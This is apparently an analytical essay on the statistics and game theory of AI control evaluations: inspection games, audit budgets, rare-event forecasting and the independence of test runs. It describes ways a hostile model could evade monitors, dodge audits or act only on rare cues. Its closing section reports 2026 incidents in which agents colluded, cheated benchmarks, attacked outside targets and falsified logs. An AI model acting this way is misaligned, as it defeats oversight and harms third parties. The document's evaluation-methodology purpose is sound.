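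An arms-control inspector may prefer no violation to a detected one, because a detected violation means that the treaty has failed to deter the other side. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both sides prefer lawful behaviour to a detected violation. In the 1960s, Michael Maschler studied what happens in this case if the inspector can commit to the probability of inspecting. Von Stengel extends this analysis, called inspector leadership.

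The smallest example has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. A successful violation is worth 1 to the inspectee and −1 to the inspector. A detected violation is worth −1 to the inspectee (the penalty factor b is 1) and −0.5 to the inspector (a second factor, a, is 0.5). The table gives the payoffs for each pair of choices in the first period, with the inspector's payoff listed first.

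| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 1 | −0.5, −1 |
| Inspector waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

In the top left cell, the inspector has wasted the inspection, and the inspectee violates safely in the second period. In the bottom left cell, the inspector still has an inspection for the last period, so the inspectee obeys again.

If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector inspects with probability 1/3. The inspectee then expects a payoff of 1/3 from obeying and the same from violating (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1). The inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3, which makes the inspector indifferent as well. The inspector expects a payoff of −2/3 in this equilibrium.

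Now suppose the inspector commits in advance to the same inspection probability of 1/3, using a roulette wheel that the inspectee can check. The inspectee is still indifferent between obeying and violating, and a slightly higher probability would make it strictly prefer to obey. It therefore obeys in the first period, and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens a third of the time. The inspector's expected payoff is now −1/3.

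Committing first halves the inspector's loss without changing the probability of inspection or the inspectee's expected payoff. A violation succeeds in 56% of games when the moves are simultaneous and in 33% when the inspector commits first. The inspector catches a violation in 22% of games with simultaneous moves and in none with commitment, so judging by detections alone would make commitment look worse, even though it reduces the inspector's loss.

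The inspector needs a binding commitment to get this result. Once the inspectee has decided to obey in the first period, the inspector would rather save the inspection for the second. An inspectee who expected that would violate in the first period. Conitzer notes of a similar game that merely stating an intention would not work, because the other player would expect the leader to go back on it.

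The order matters here because the inspector loses 0.5 even when it catches a violation. If it gained 1 instead, the game would be zero-sum and the inspector would expect −1/3 in either order.

A control evaluation usually avoids this problem because it defines success in a zero-sum way. The red team tries to make measured safety as low as possible, and the blue team tries to keep it high. Von Stengel's two-period game shows the same thing when b = 0, the setting that seemed natural for a hostile model. The inspector then inspects in the first period half the time, and the violation succeeds in 50% of games whether or not the inspector commits first. Committing first still reduces the inspector's loss from 0.67 to 0.5, but only because there are no detected violations to add to it.

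The company pays for audits and loses money if it shuts the model down, so if it sets its audit budget in its own interest, it is not playing a zero-sum game, even if its evaluators are.

### Airport police and air marshals

Security forces have used Stackelberg games to plan patrols since August 2007, when the police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling vehicle checkpoints with a program called ARMOR. Later that year they added patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the game. The police commit to odds for each combination of checkpoints. The attacker, who has watched long enough to learn the odds, then picks a road without knowing which combination was drawn that day. The payoffs are not zero-sum, because an attacker may benefit from the publicity even if caught.

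A second program, IRIS, assigned US air marshals to flights. Marshals are hard to spot, and an attacker might not study their schedule, so the order of moves was uncertain. Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether a defender who plans for a watching attacker does badly if the attacker isn't watching.

In general, the answer can be yes. In the first game, the row player is the leader, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

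| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from a than from b. If both move at once, the leader therefore plays a, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 1. A leader who can commit to b gets 2, because the follower then prefers d. The best commitment is to play a and b half the time each. The follower is then indifferent, and if it plays d, the leader gets 2.5 on average. (If nobody can count on the follower to break the tie this way, the leader can play b 51% of the time and get 2.49.)

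The leader gains by committing to play b half the time, even though a is better against any given move by the follower. If the follower can't see the commitment and plays c, mixing gives the leader 0.5, while always playing a would give 1.

Security games have more structure than this, because the defender always prefers the attacker's chosen target to be guarded and the attacker always prefers it unguarded. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker hits only one target and any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Under these conditions, a defender's optimal plan against an attacker who watches first is also a best response to an attacker who cannot see the plan but plays an equilibrium strategy.

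The Los Angeles system meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time. The air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked, and the attackers would have to believe it.

Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has one marshal and two round trips. The attacker is interested only in the two flights of the first trip. The defender can tolerate an attack on the outbound flight (a payoff of 10 if it is guarded and 9 if not) but not on the return flight (−2 if guarded and −3 if not). Guarding the first trip more than half the time would push the attacker from the outbound flight to the return. If the attacker can watch, the defender therefore sends the marshal on the second trip half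 the time, even though the attacker has no interest in those flights, and gets 9.5. If the attacker can't watch, the defender has no reason to guard the second trip, so the marshal is always on the first. The attacker then chooses the return flight, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases were uncommon. In batches of 1,000 random games with ten targets, the committed strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games with a single attack, even when the condition did not hold. The share fell to zero as the number of possible schedules grew. This is encouraging for air marshal scheduling, where there are many flights to choose from.

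### Attackers with several targets

With two or three simultaneous attacks, the two solutions did not match in many games, including games where guards could cover any single target. One of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples has three targets, one guard and an attacker who hits two targets. The defender loses 10 if target A is attacked while guarded and 11 if it is attacked unguarded. For B or C, the defender loses 0 if the target is guarded and 3 if it is not. The attacker prefers A unless the defender guards it well.

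If the attacker can see the guard schedule, the defender should guard A two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker choose B and C for both attacks. If the attacker can't see the schedule, guarding A doesn't affect where the attacker strikes. Guarding A saves only 1 if A is attacked, while guarding B or C saves 3 if that target is attacked, so in equilibrium the defender leaves A unguarded.

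The table gives the defender's expected payoff from each schedule. In the last column, the attacker can't see the schedule and assumes the defender has left A unguarded.

| Schedule | Attacker sees the odds | Attacker does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| A two-thirds of the time, B and C one-sixth each | −5 | −12.8 |
| B and C half the time each, never A | −12.5 | −12.5 |

In this example, wrongly assuming that the attacker is watching lowers the defender's payoff by 0.3, while wrongly assuming that it isn't lowers the payoff by 7.5. Planning for a watching attacker is therefore the better choice if there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker can see the schedule. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but the same calculation can handle uncertainty about the order of moves without assuming one order.

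An AI model running as many copies can also attack several targets at once. If a company guards its most sensitive system mainly to divert attacks to other targets, the benefit depends on the model knowing about the guard. A red team that has read the safeguards will respond to the guard, but a deployed model that hasn't may attack the sensitive system anyway. The usual assumption that the adversary knows the defences can then make the company look safer than it is. This can happen only if the adversary has some goal other than doing the company as much damage as possible. Otherwise the game is again zero-sum, and the minimax theorem applies however many targets there are.

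### What the airport figures depend on

In a model of the Los Angeles airport patrols, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams placed with equal odds. Pita and colleagues give expected rewards of 1.37 and −1.47 respectively for one Friday. These rewards were calculated from payoffs that experts estimated, not observed at the airport, and the calculation assumes that attackers know the patrol odds and respond as well as they can.

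Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, reviewed how much such results depended on the assumptions. When they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. The results also hardly changed when they assumed that an attacker who is indifferent between targets always picks the worst one for the police, instead of the one the police would prefer.

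The same review describes a more direct test of the order of moves. Volunteers played a computer game in which they tried to steal pirates' gold, and earned more money the better they did. They could see the pirates' guarding odds perfectly in some versions, and partly or not at all in others. ARMOR's odds did better than equal odds in every version, often by a large margin. This supports ranking ARMOR's schedule above the equal-odds one under several assumptions about what attackers know, but the volunteers were not real terrorists and the experiment could not confirm the payoffs.

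The airport's own records provide much less information. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many weapons got past. There is also no way to count the attackers who stayed away.

### Schedules that leak or repeat

Before ARMOR, the Los Angeles police staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it in a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. An attacker could predict tomorrow's location from the sequence or drive past in the morning to find today's. This corresponds to the case in the three-period example where the violator sees the schedule and always succeeds.

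Choosing the location at random each day would remove the first weakness but not the second. Conitzer distinguishes committing to probabilities from picking an action at random and then showing it to the opponent. A leader who has to show the chosen action gains nothing from picking it at random, because the follower responds to the action itself. ARMOR's schedules moved the checkpoints during the day.

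Exceptions can also make the schedule predictable. ARMOR lets officers forbid or require a checkpoint, since they may have intelligence that the program lacks. Pita and colleagues give an example with three roads and two checkpoints. The program would cover roads A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. If officers forbid a checkpoint on road C, the program covers A and B every time. It warns users about some such changes but doesn't prevent them, and if exceptions were frequent, its guarantee would no longer hold. Taylor and colleagues report that, in practice, users chose not to modify the recommended schedules.

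A software company could make the same mistake by exempting urgent fixes from audits. Auditors might check a random 2% of all other changes, but a model that can get its work labelled urgent would avoid audits, and the audit rate reported in the evaluation would still be 2%.

Airport police have to put up a checkpoint before the cars arrive. If the company holds back each day's changes until the evening, it can wait until the model has finished its work before picking at random which changes to audit. The model may know the odds of an audit, but it can't know which changes will be audited, because they haven't been picked yet. A monitor is harder to keep unpredictable, because it usually treats the same input the same way every time, so an adversary who learns its blind spot can exploit it again.

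Suppose a company has two monitors and two possible attacks, and its auditors have time to follow up only one monitor's warnings each day. With the first monitor, they catch attack A 90% of the time and attack B 40% of the time. With the second, the figures are reversed. If the company always uses the same monitor and the model chooses its attack based on which one that is, detection is 40%. If the company picks a monitor at random each day, detection is 65% for either attack. If the evaluators choose the monitor after seeing the attack, they will report 90%. All three estimates use the same four measured detection rates and differ only because of the assumed order of moves.

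### Patching and retesting

The minimax theorem is about the best strategies available to each side. But real teams stop searching when they run out of time or ideas, so whichever team searched last has an advantage.

The three-period game shows this in an extreme form. Suppose each side responds only to the other's latest choice. The inspector picks period 1, so the violator picks period 2. The inspector then moves to period 2, the violator moves to period 3, and so on without end. The violator's reported success rate is 100% if the exercise stops after the violator's turn and 0% if it stops after the inspector's. It is never 67%, the true value of the game. If the inspector instead has to plan against all three periods the violator has used so far, its best strategy is to inspect each with equal probability, and the reported rate is 67%.

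In a control evaluation, the red team normally moves last, which gives a conservative safety estimate for one fixed set of safeguards if the red team searches well enough. If developers then patch the safeguards to fix what the red team found and repeat the test with the old attacks, the blue team has moved last.

Suppose, using invented figures, that auditors catch attack A 90% of the time and attack B 40% of the time, so the evaluation reports 40%. The blue team then changes the monitor to deal with B. In a retest, auditors catch A 70% of the time and B 80% of the time. A report that covers only B will give 80%, and one that covers both attacks will give 70%. If the red team gets time to study the new monitor, it may find attack C, which auditors catch 45% of the time. In that case, the patch still helped, but it raised the lowest catch rate by 5 percentage points rather than 30 or 40.

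The retest is still useful as an upper limit. If auditors catch A only 70% of the time, the worst-case detection rate can't be higher than 70%, whatever else the red team might find. The inventors' own scores for the image-recognition defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated were also upper limits.

### Defenders who adapt

A test in which the red team moves last may underestimate safety for a company that responds quickly. The red team learns during the test but the company doesn't, whereas real companies fix weaknesses when they find them. A deployed model may also know much less about the safeguards than a red team that has read the documentation.

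A company should get less credit for adapting when the model has other methods to switch to. Suppose a model makes ten attempts against the idealised monitor with a 2% budget, which catches 48% of attacks. If the company only blocks the attacks it catches, the model succeeds 5.2 times on average. If the first detection of a method also lets the company make that method useless for good, a model with one method succeeds 1.1 times on average, and a model with two succeeds 2.1 times. A model that always has another equally effective method still succeeds 5.2 times.

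The company also has to notice an attack before it can learn from it, so patching doesn't prevent any successes before the first detection. If one success is enough to cause the harm, a model with a single method has a 52% chance of causing it, the same as if the first detection ended the deployment. If the model has a new method after every detection, the chance is 99.9%.

The number of successful attempts also depends on how quickly the company patches. If a patch takes a week and the model makes all ten attempts within that week, even a model with one method averages 5.2 successes. A promise to patch within a week is also a strategy, and an adversary who knows about it can plan around it.

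Evaluators can therefore test the patching routine along with the monitor. During the exercise, the blue team would fix what it detects, with the same delays and staffing as in deployment, and would not be told about the attacks it missed. The red team would know the routine and could keep attacking after each patch. The company would then get credit for adapting, but would not get the last move in the evaluation.

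## From tested runs to a long deployment: what flight software showed

Suppose the red team stages 300 attacks after the final patch and the auditors catch every one. The true failure rate may still be above zero. Safeguards that let through one attack in 1,000 would pass a test of this size 74% of the time, and a deployed model may have far more than 300 chances to attack.

### The rule of three

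Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds. If the N attacks in a test are independent and all have the same p, the probability that none succeeds is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N = 2.996 / N ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no successful attack, the upper bound is 1%. If one attack had succeeded, the bound would be about 4.7/N, or 1.6%.

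Now suppose that the deployed model attacks T times and that a detection only blocks the attack in question. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 1% and T = 1,000, the probability of at least one failure is 99.996%. With p = 0, which is also consistent with a clean test, it is zero. Evaluators therefore learn almost nothing from 300 clean trials about a model that attacks in each of the 1,000 changes it writes in a day.

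Claiming 95% safety over 1,000 attacks requires an upper bound of 0.0051% on p, which takes about 58,000 clean trials. The table gives the requirement for other safety levels, always with 95% confidence in the bound.

| Safety claimed over 1,000 attacks | Highest acceptable p | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.069% | 4,300 |
| 90% | 0.011% | 28,000 |
| 95% | 0.0051% | 58,000 |
| 99% | 0.0010% | 300,000 |
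| 99.9% | 0.0001% | 3 million |

The number of trials required grows in proportion to T. If a model attacked in all 90,000 changes of a 90-day deployment, 95% safety would require 5.3 million trials.

If the first detection ends the deployment, the testing requirement falls to about a thousandth, because the chance of at least one success stays at p. Evaluators then need p to be at most 5%, and 59 clean trials are enough for a deployment of any length. This depends on the company actually shutting the model down and on the model not launching many attacks at once. A trial also counts as clean only if auditors caught the attack, because an attack that failed unnoticed would leave the model free to try again.

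### A million years of test flights

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many.

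Software doesn't wear out, and a program may respond identically each time it gets the same input. But nobody can predict the sequence of inputs a flight will produce, so failures still occur as if at random, and engineers can give them a rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli applied the same compounding formula as above to a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to see a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

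Measuring how quickly a program improved as programmers fixed its bugs, and projecting the trend forward, did not provide a practical shortcut. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it to the required level, which it reached after 23 fixes. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The figures for six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight.

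Progress is slow because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fix takes longer to reach and removes less risk. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system in which twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to the next failure by a factor of only 3.7. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

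A red team that finds attacks one by one, with a patch after each, should expect something similar. The attacks it finds first will tend to be the easiest to find. Evaluators also cannot simply add the clean trials from before a patch to those from after it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault of unlimited severity, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident in the fix.

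### What prior beliefs and design can add

The rule of three uses nothing but the test results. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayesian statistics gives them a way to combine a prior belief about the failure rate with the data. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an observer with almost no prior knowledge. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is

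t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean trials, the Bayesian formula gives a 50% chance of getting through another 1,000, while the rule of three supports a claim of only 5%. The Bayesian figure averages over all possible failure rates, weighted by how plausible they are, whereas the rule of three assumes the worst rate that the test has not ruled out. For 95% safety over 1,000 attacks, the Bayesian formula requires 19,000 clean trials instead of 58,000. A developer could cut testing by two-thirds by changing the statistical method, which is a good reason to report the method. That reduction doesn't help much with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

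A stronger prior belief would help, but then the conclusion comes mostly from that belief and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only 1,000. Under one prior that allows this conclusion, the chance is already 46% before the test, and the test raises it only to 50%.

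A company might justify such a belief by its record with similar products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the company knows nothing else about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They thought that combining a good record with a long clean test would give more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more. A record is even weaker evidence in AI control, because a developer can't count earlier deployments as successes against a hostile model unless it knows that the earlier models were hostile.

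How much redundancy reduces the chance of failure depends on whether the redundant parts err independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version errs on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two err on the same input. If they err independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failure per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

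The same difficulty arises with two AI monitors. If each misses 1% of attacks, both miss 0.01% of attacks if their errors are independent, and up to 1% if they aren't. A test with 300 attacks is too small to establish whether the errors are independent. Even if the true rate of joint misses were 0.5%, fifty times the rate under independence, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no joint misses in the test.

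Evidence about a system's design can support a different kind of claim, that the system has no relevant fault. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call the chance of this the "probability of perfection" and argue that good engineering practice is evidence for it rather than for any particular failure rate. The distinction matters in a long deployment because the probability of perfection doesn't compound. If evaluators are 96% sure that a model's machine has no working connection to the outside, the chance that the model sends a file out through such a connection is at most 4%, whether it tries once or a million times. This kind of argument is unlikely to work for a monitor that assigns suspicion scores, because evaluators already know that it misses some attacks.

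The 96% needs its own justification. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the installed system. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend making these arguments easier from the design stage by limiting the number of interacting components that an analyst has to model together.

Regulators mostly accepted less than proof of software reliability. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote in 1993 set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy enough results. They paraphrased this, a little unkindly, as requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying it by some other, insufficient method. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that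 needed more safety had to use separate protection systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard.

None of this sets a universal numerical limit, and Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who said they had proposed one. By 2011 computers had become so cheap that engineers could simulate very long tests, and the two wrote that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the outputs was correct. AI evaluators can run long tests more easily than the engineers of 1993 could. If an automated attack run costs a dollar, a large developer can easily afford 58,000 of them. But if those runs repeat the same few attack strategies, they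 give a precise figure only for those strategies.

### Extrapolating from near misses

When a test produces no failures, evaluators can learn more from it if they can measure how close each trial came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this idea to forecast how models would behave over many more queries than the researchers had tested.

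They began with the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is the chance that a model's response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a refusal every time anyone tries it may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many responses, or compute the probability of one specific harmful response from the model's own output probabilities. They then convert each probability p into a score:

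score = −ln(−ln p)

The conversion stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that extending a straight line can never give a probability above 100%. The researchers take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would exceed each one. With 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 would exceed the highest score and one in 100 the tenth highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

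ln(share above the score) ≈ a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. For a deployment of n queries, they forecast the worst query's score as the score that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, which is −(ln n + b)/a. They then reverse the conversion to turn this score back into a probability.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. −ln p therefore falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst query is 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

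To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, extrapolated from small samples and compared the forecasts with the remaining queries. The samples contained 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments contained 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for a related measure. For the worst query, the extrapolation missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The extrapolation was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses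 were small in absolute terms.

In another experiment, closer to the concerns of AI control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. In tests where it never favoured the misaligned answer, the forecast of its highest probability of choosing that answer was off by 14 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

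They also acknowledged that a forecast based on only ten scores depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. Relying on so few scores is normal for the field. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that its estimators use only a small part of any sample. They acknowledged too that the method assumes deployment queries come from the same source as test queries, whereas real adversaries may adapt.

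Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried. They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. In their example, a prompt type occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but a deployment with ten billion would include it about a hundred times, and no line through the other scores would predict the model's behavior on those prompts.

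A hostile model could deliberately make the second assumption fail. If it attacks only when it sees a rare cue, testers can't learn from its behaviour on ordinary tasks how it will respond to the cue. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but neither involved a model that was trying to mislead its testers.

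Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making the rare event happen more often and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample responses from an unsafe model and weight each one by how much less likely the tested model is to produce it. If the unsafe model gives 50 harmful responses out of 500, and each is 1,000 times less likely from the tested model, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 responses to produce 50 harmful ones. Angell and colleagues report estimates of about this size from 500 samples, but each applies to a single query.

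*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare events in stages. The method finds, for example, the most extreme tenth of responses, then searches near the prompts that produced them for the most extreme tenth of that group, and so on. Four stages lead to an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Estimating how often models produced extremely long outputs took as few as 200 evaluations. However, the probabilities apply to artificial prompts drawn from a mathematical formula, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

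### Thresholds that rest on one or two runs

Rare events also cause problems with the honest runs in a control evaluation. The audit threshold depends on the highest honest scores, and with 500 honest runs and an audit budget of 0.3%, only one or two runs score above the threshold.

Suppose evaluators test 500 honest runs and set the threshold just below the second-highest score, for a nominal budget of 0.4%. Another 500 runs would give a different threshold, and in 95% of such draws the share of all honest work above it would lie between 0.05% and 1.1%. The idealised monitor's true detection rate at a 0.4% budget is 26%, but within that 95% range the evaluators could report a rate anywhere from 10% to 39%. At a 2% budget, ten honest runs lie above the threshold, and the range of reported rates narrows to between 37% and 57%, around a true rate of 48%.

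Staging more attacks would not make the threshold less uncertain. It would only reduce the error from chance variation in the number caught, which with 200 attacks is about six percentage points either way at the smaller budget. To make the threshold more certain, evaluators need more honest runs, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the budget. Getting ten of them above the threshold takes 500 runs at 2%, about 3,300 at 0.3% and 10,000 at 0.1%. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* evaluates safety at a 4% budget because much smaller budgets would require far more samples, although it describes 1% or even 0.1% as more plausible in practice.

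A company that audits its three most suspicious changes each day doesn't need a score threshold and will stay exactly within its budget. But its evaluators still have to estimate how often an attack would rank among the top three of 1,000 changes, and that depends on the same few extreme scores from honest work. They could fit a line to the highest scores and extend it, as Jones and colleagues do, if they assume that the strangest honest work in deployment will resemble the strangest they have already seen.

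## When runs are not independent: the agent incidents of summer 2026

The rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure, assumes that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. In July 2026, AI agents in supposedly separate test runs influenced each other in two incidents, one at OpenAI and one at AISI. Neither incident involved a control evaluation, but the published counts can be used to test the assumption.

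### About 1,200 agents in contact

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had made contact with each other on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

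How quickly agents joined the attack is the most direct evidence against independence. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them made a breakthrough, and participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. If the agents had been acting independently, one agent's success would not have affected what the others did.

The agents had more in common than the board. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of a single internal research model. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Many agents wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts, an idea they got from the paper describing the benchmark. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, and the investigators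 don't know why. Even without any messages, the shared model and faulty tasks would probably have made failures cluster.

The failure rate depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board, but at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

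Contact with other agents may not explain the whole gap between 3.5% and 90%. Agents that were already trying to cheat were more likely to find the board, and OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for agents that had used the board. The investigators therefore had no comparison group of similar agents that never made contact.

The counts are also approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Wijk and colleagues caution that these agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. At least 96 transcripts also contained small entries that the agents under investigation had falsified.

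### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The second incident has a clearer denominator. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%.

The overall rate conceals large differences between models. The table uses AISI's counts and calculates the intervals in the same way.

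| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

Without Mythos 5, one run in 79 would have been affected, or 1.3%. The 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, and it isn't the rate for any single model.

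AISI also counted 19 separate actions in the 10 affected runs. *Incident Report*, a post on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), quotes a passage of AISI's technical report that gives this count alongside the 122 attempts. One run can contribute several actions, so dividing 19 by 122 does not give the share of runs that went wrong. The result is 15.6%, with an apparent interval of 10.2% to 23.0%, which excludes the run-level rate of 8.2%.

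Counting actions also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. The standard error of a count of rare, independent events is roughly the square root of the count, which is 23% of the count for 19 events and 32% for 10. An agent that creates a fake identity and then uses it to send a message has taken two actions, but evaluators learn little from the second about how often a new run would go wrong.

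Even 10 may overstate the number of independent failures. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. One of the agents left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. If, hypothetically, five of the ten affected runs went wrong only because of what earlier runs had left, the rate at which runs went wrong by themselves would be 5 in 122, or 4.1%, with an interval of 1.8% to 9.2%. This lower rate would be the better guide for a model working alone. For many copies with access to the same websites, evaluators would also need to know how many further failures each initial failure tends to cause.

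Because of the test conditions, either rate is only a limited guide to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Willison found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the intended task. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it plans an independent review by METR.

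A follow-up that AISI published on 28 September 2026 used simulations instead of the live internet. Comparing models requires repeating a test under the same conditions, which is easier in a simulation. In these tests, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models.

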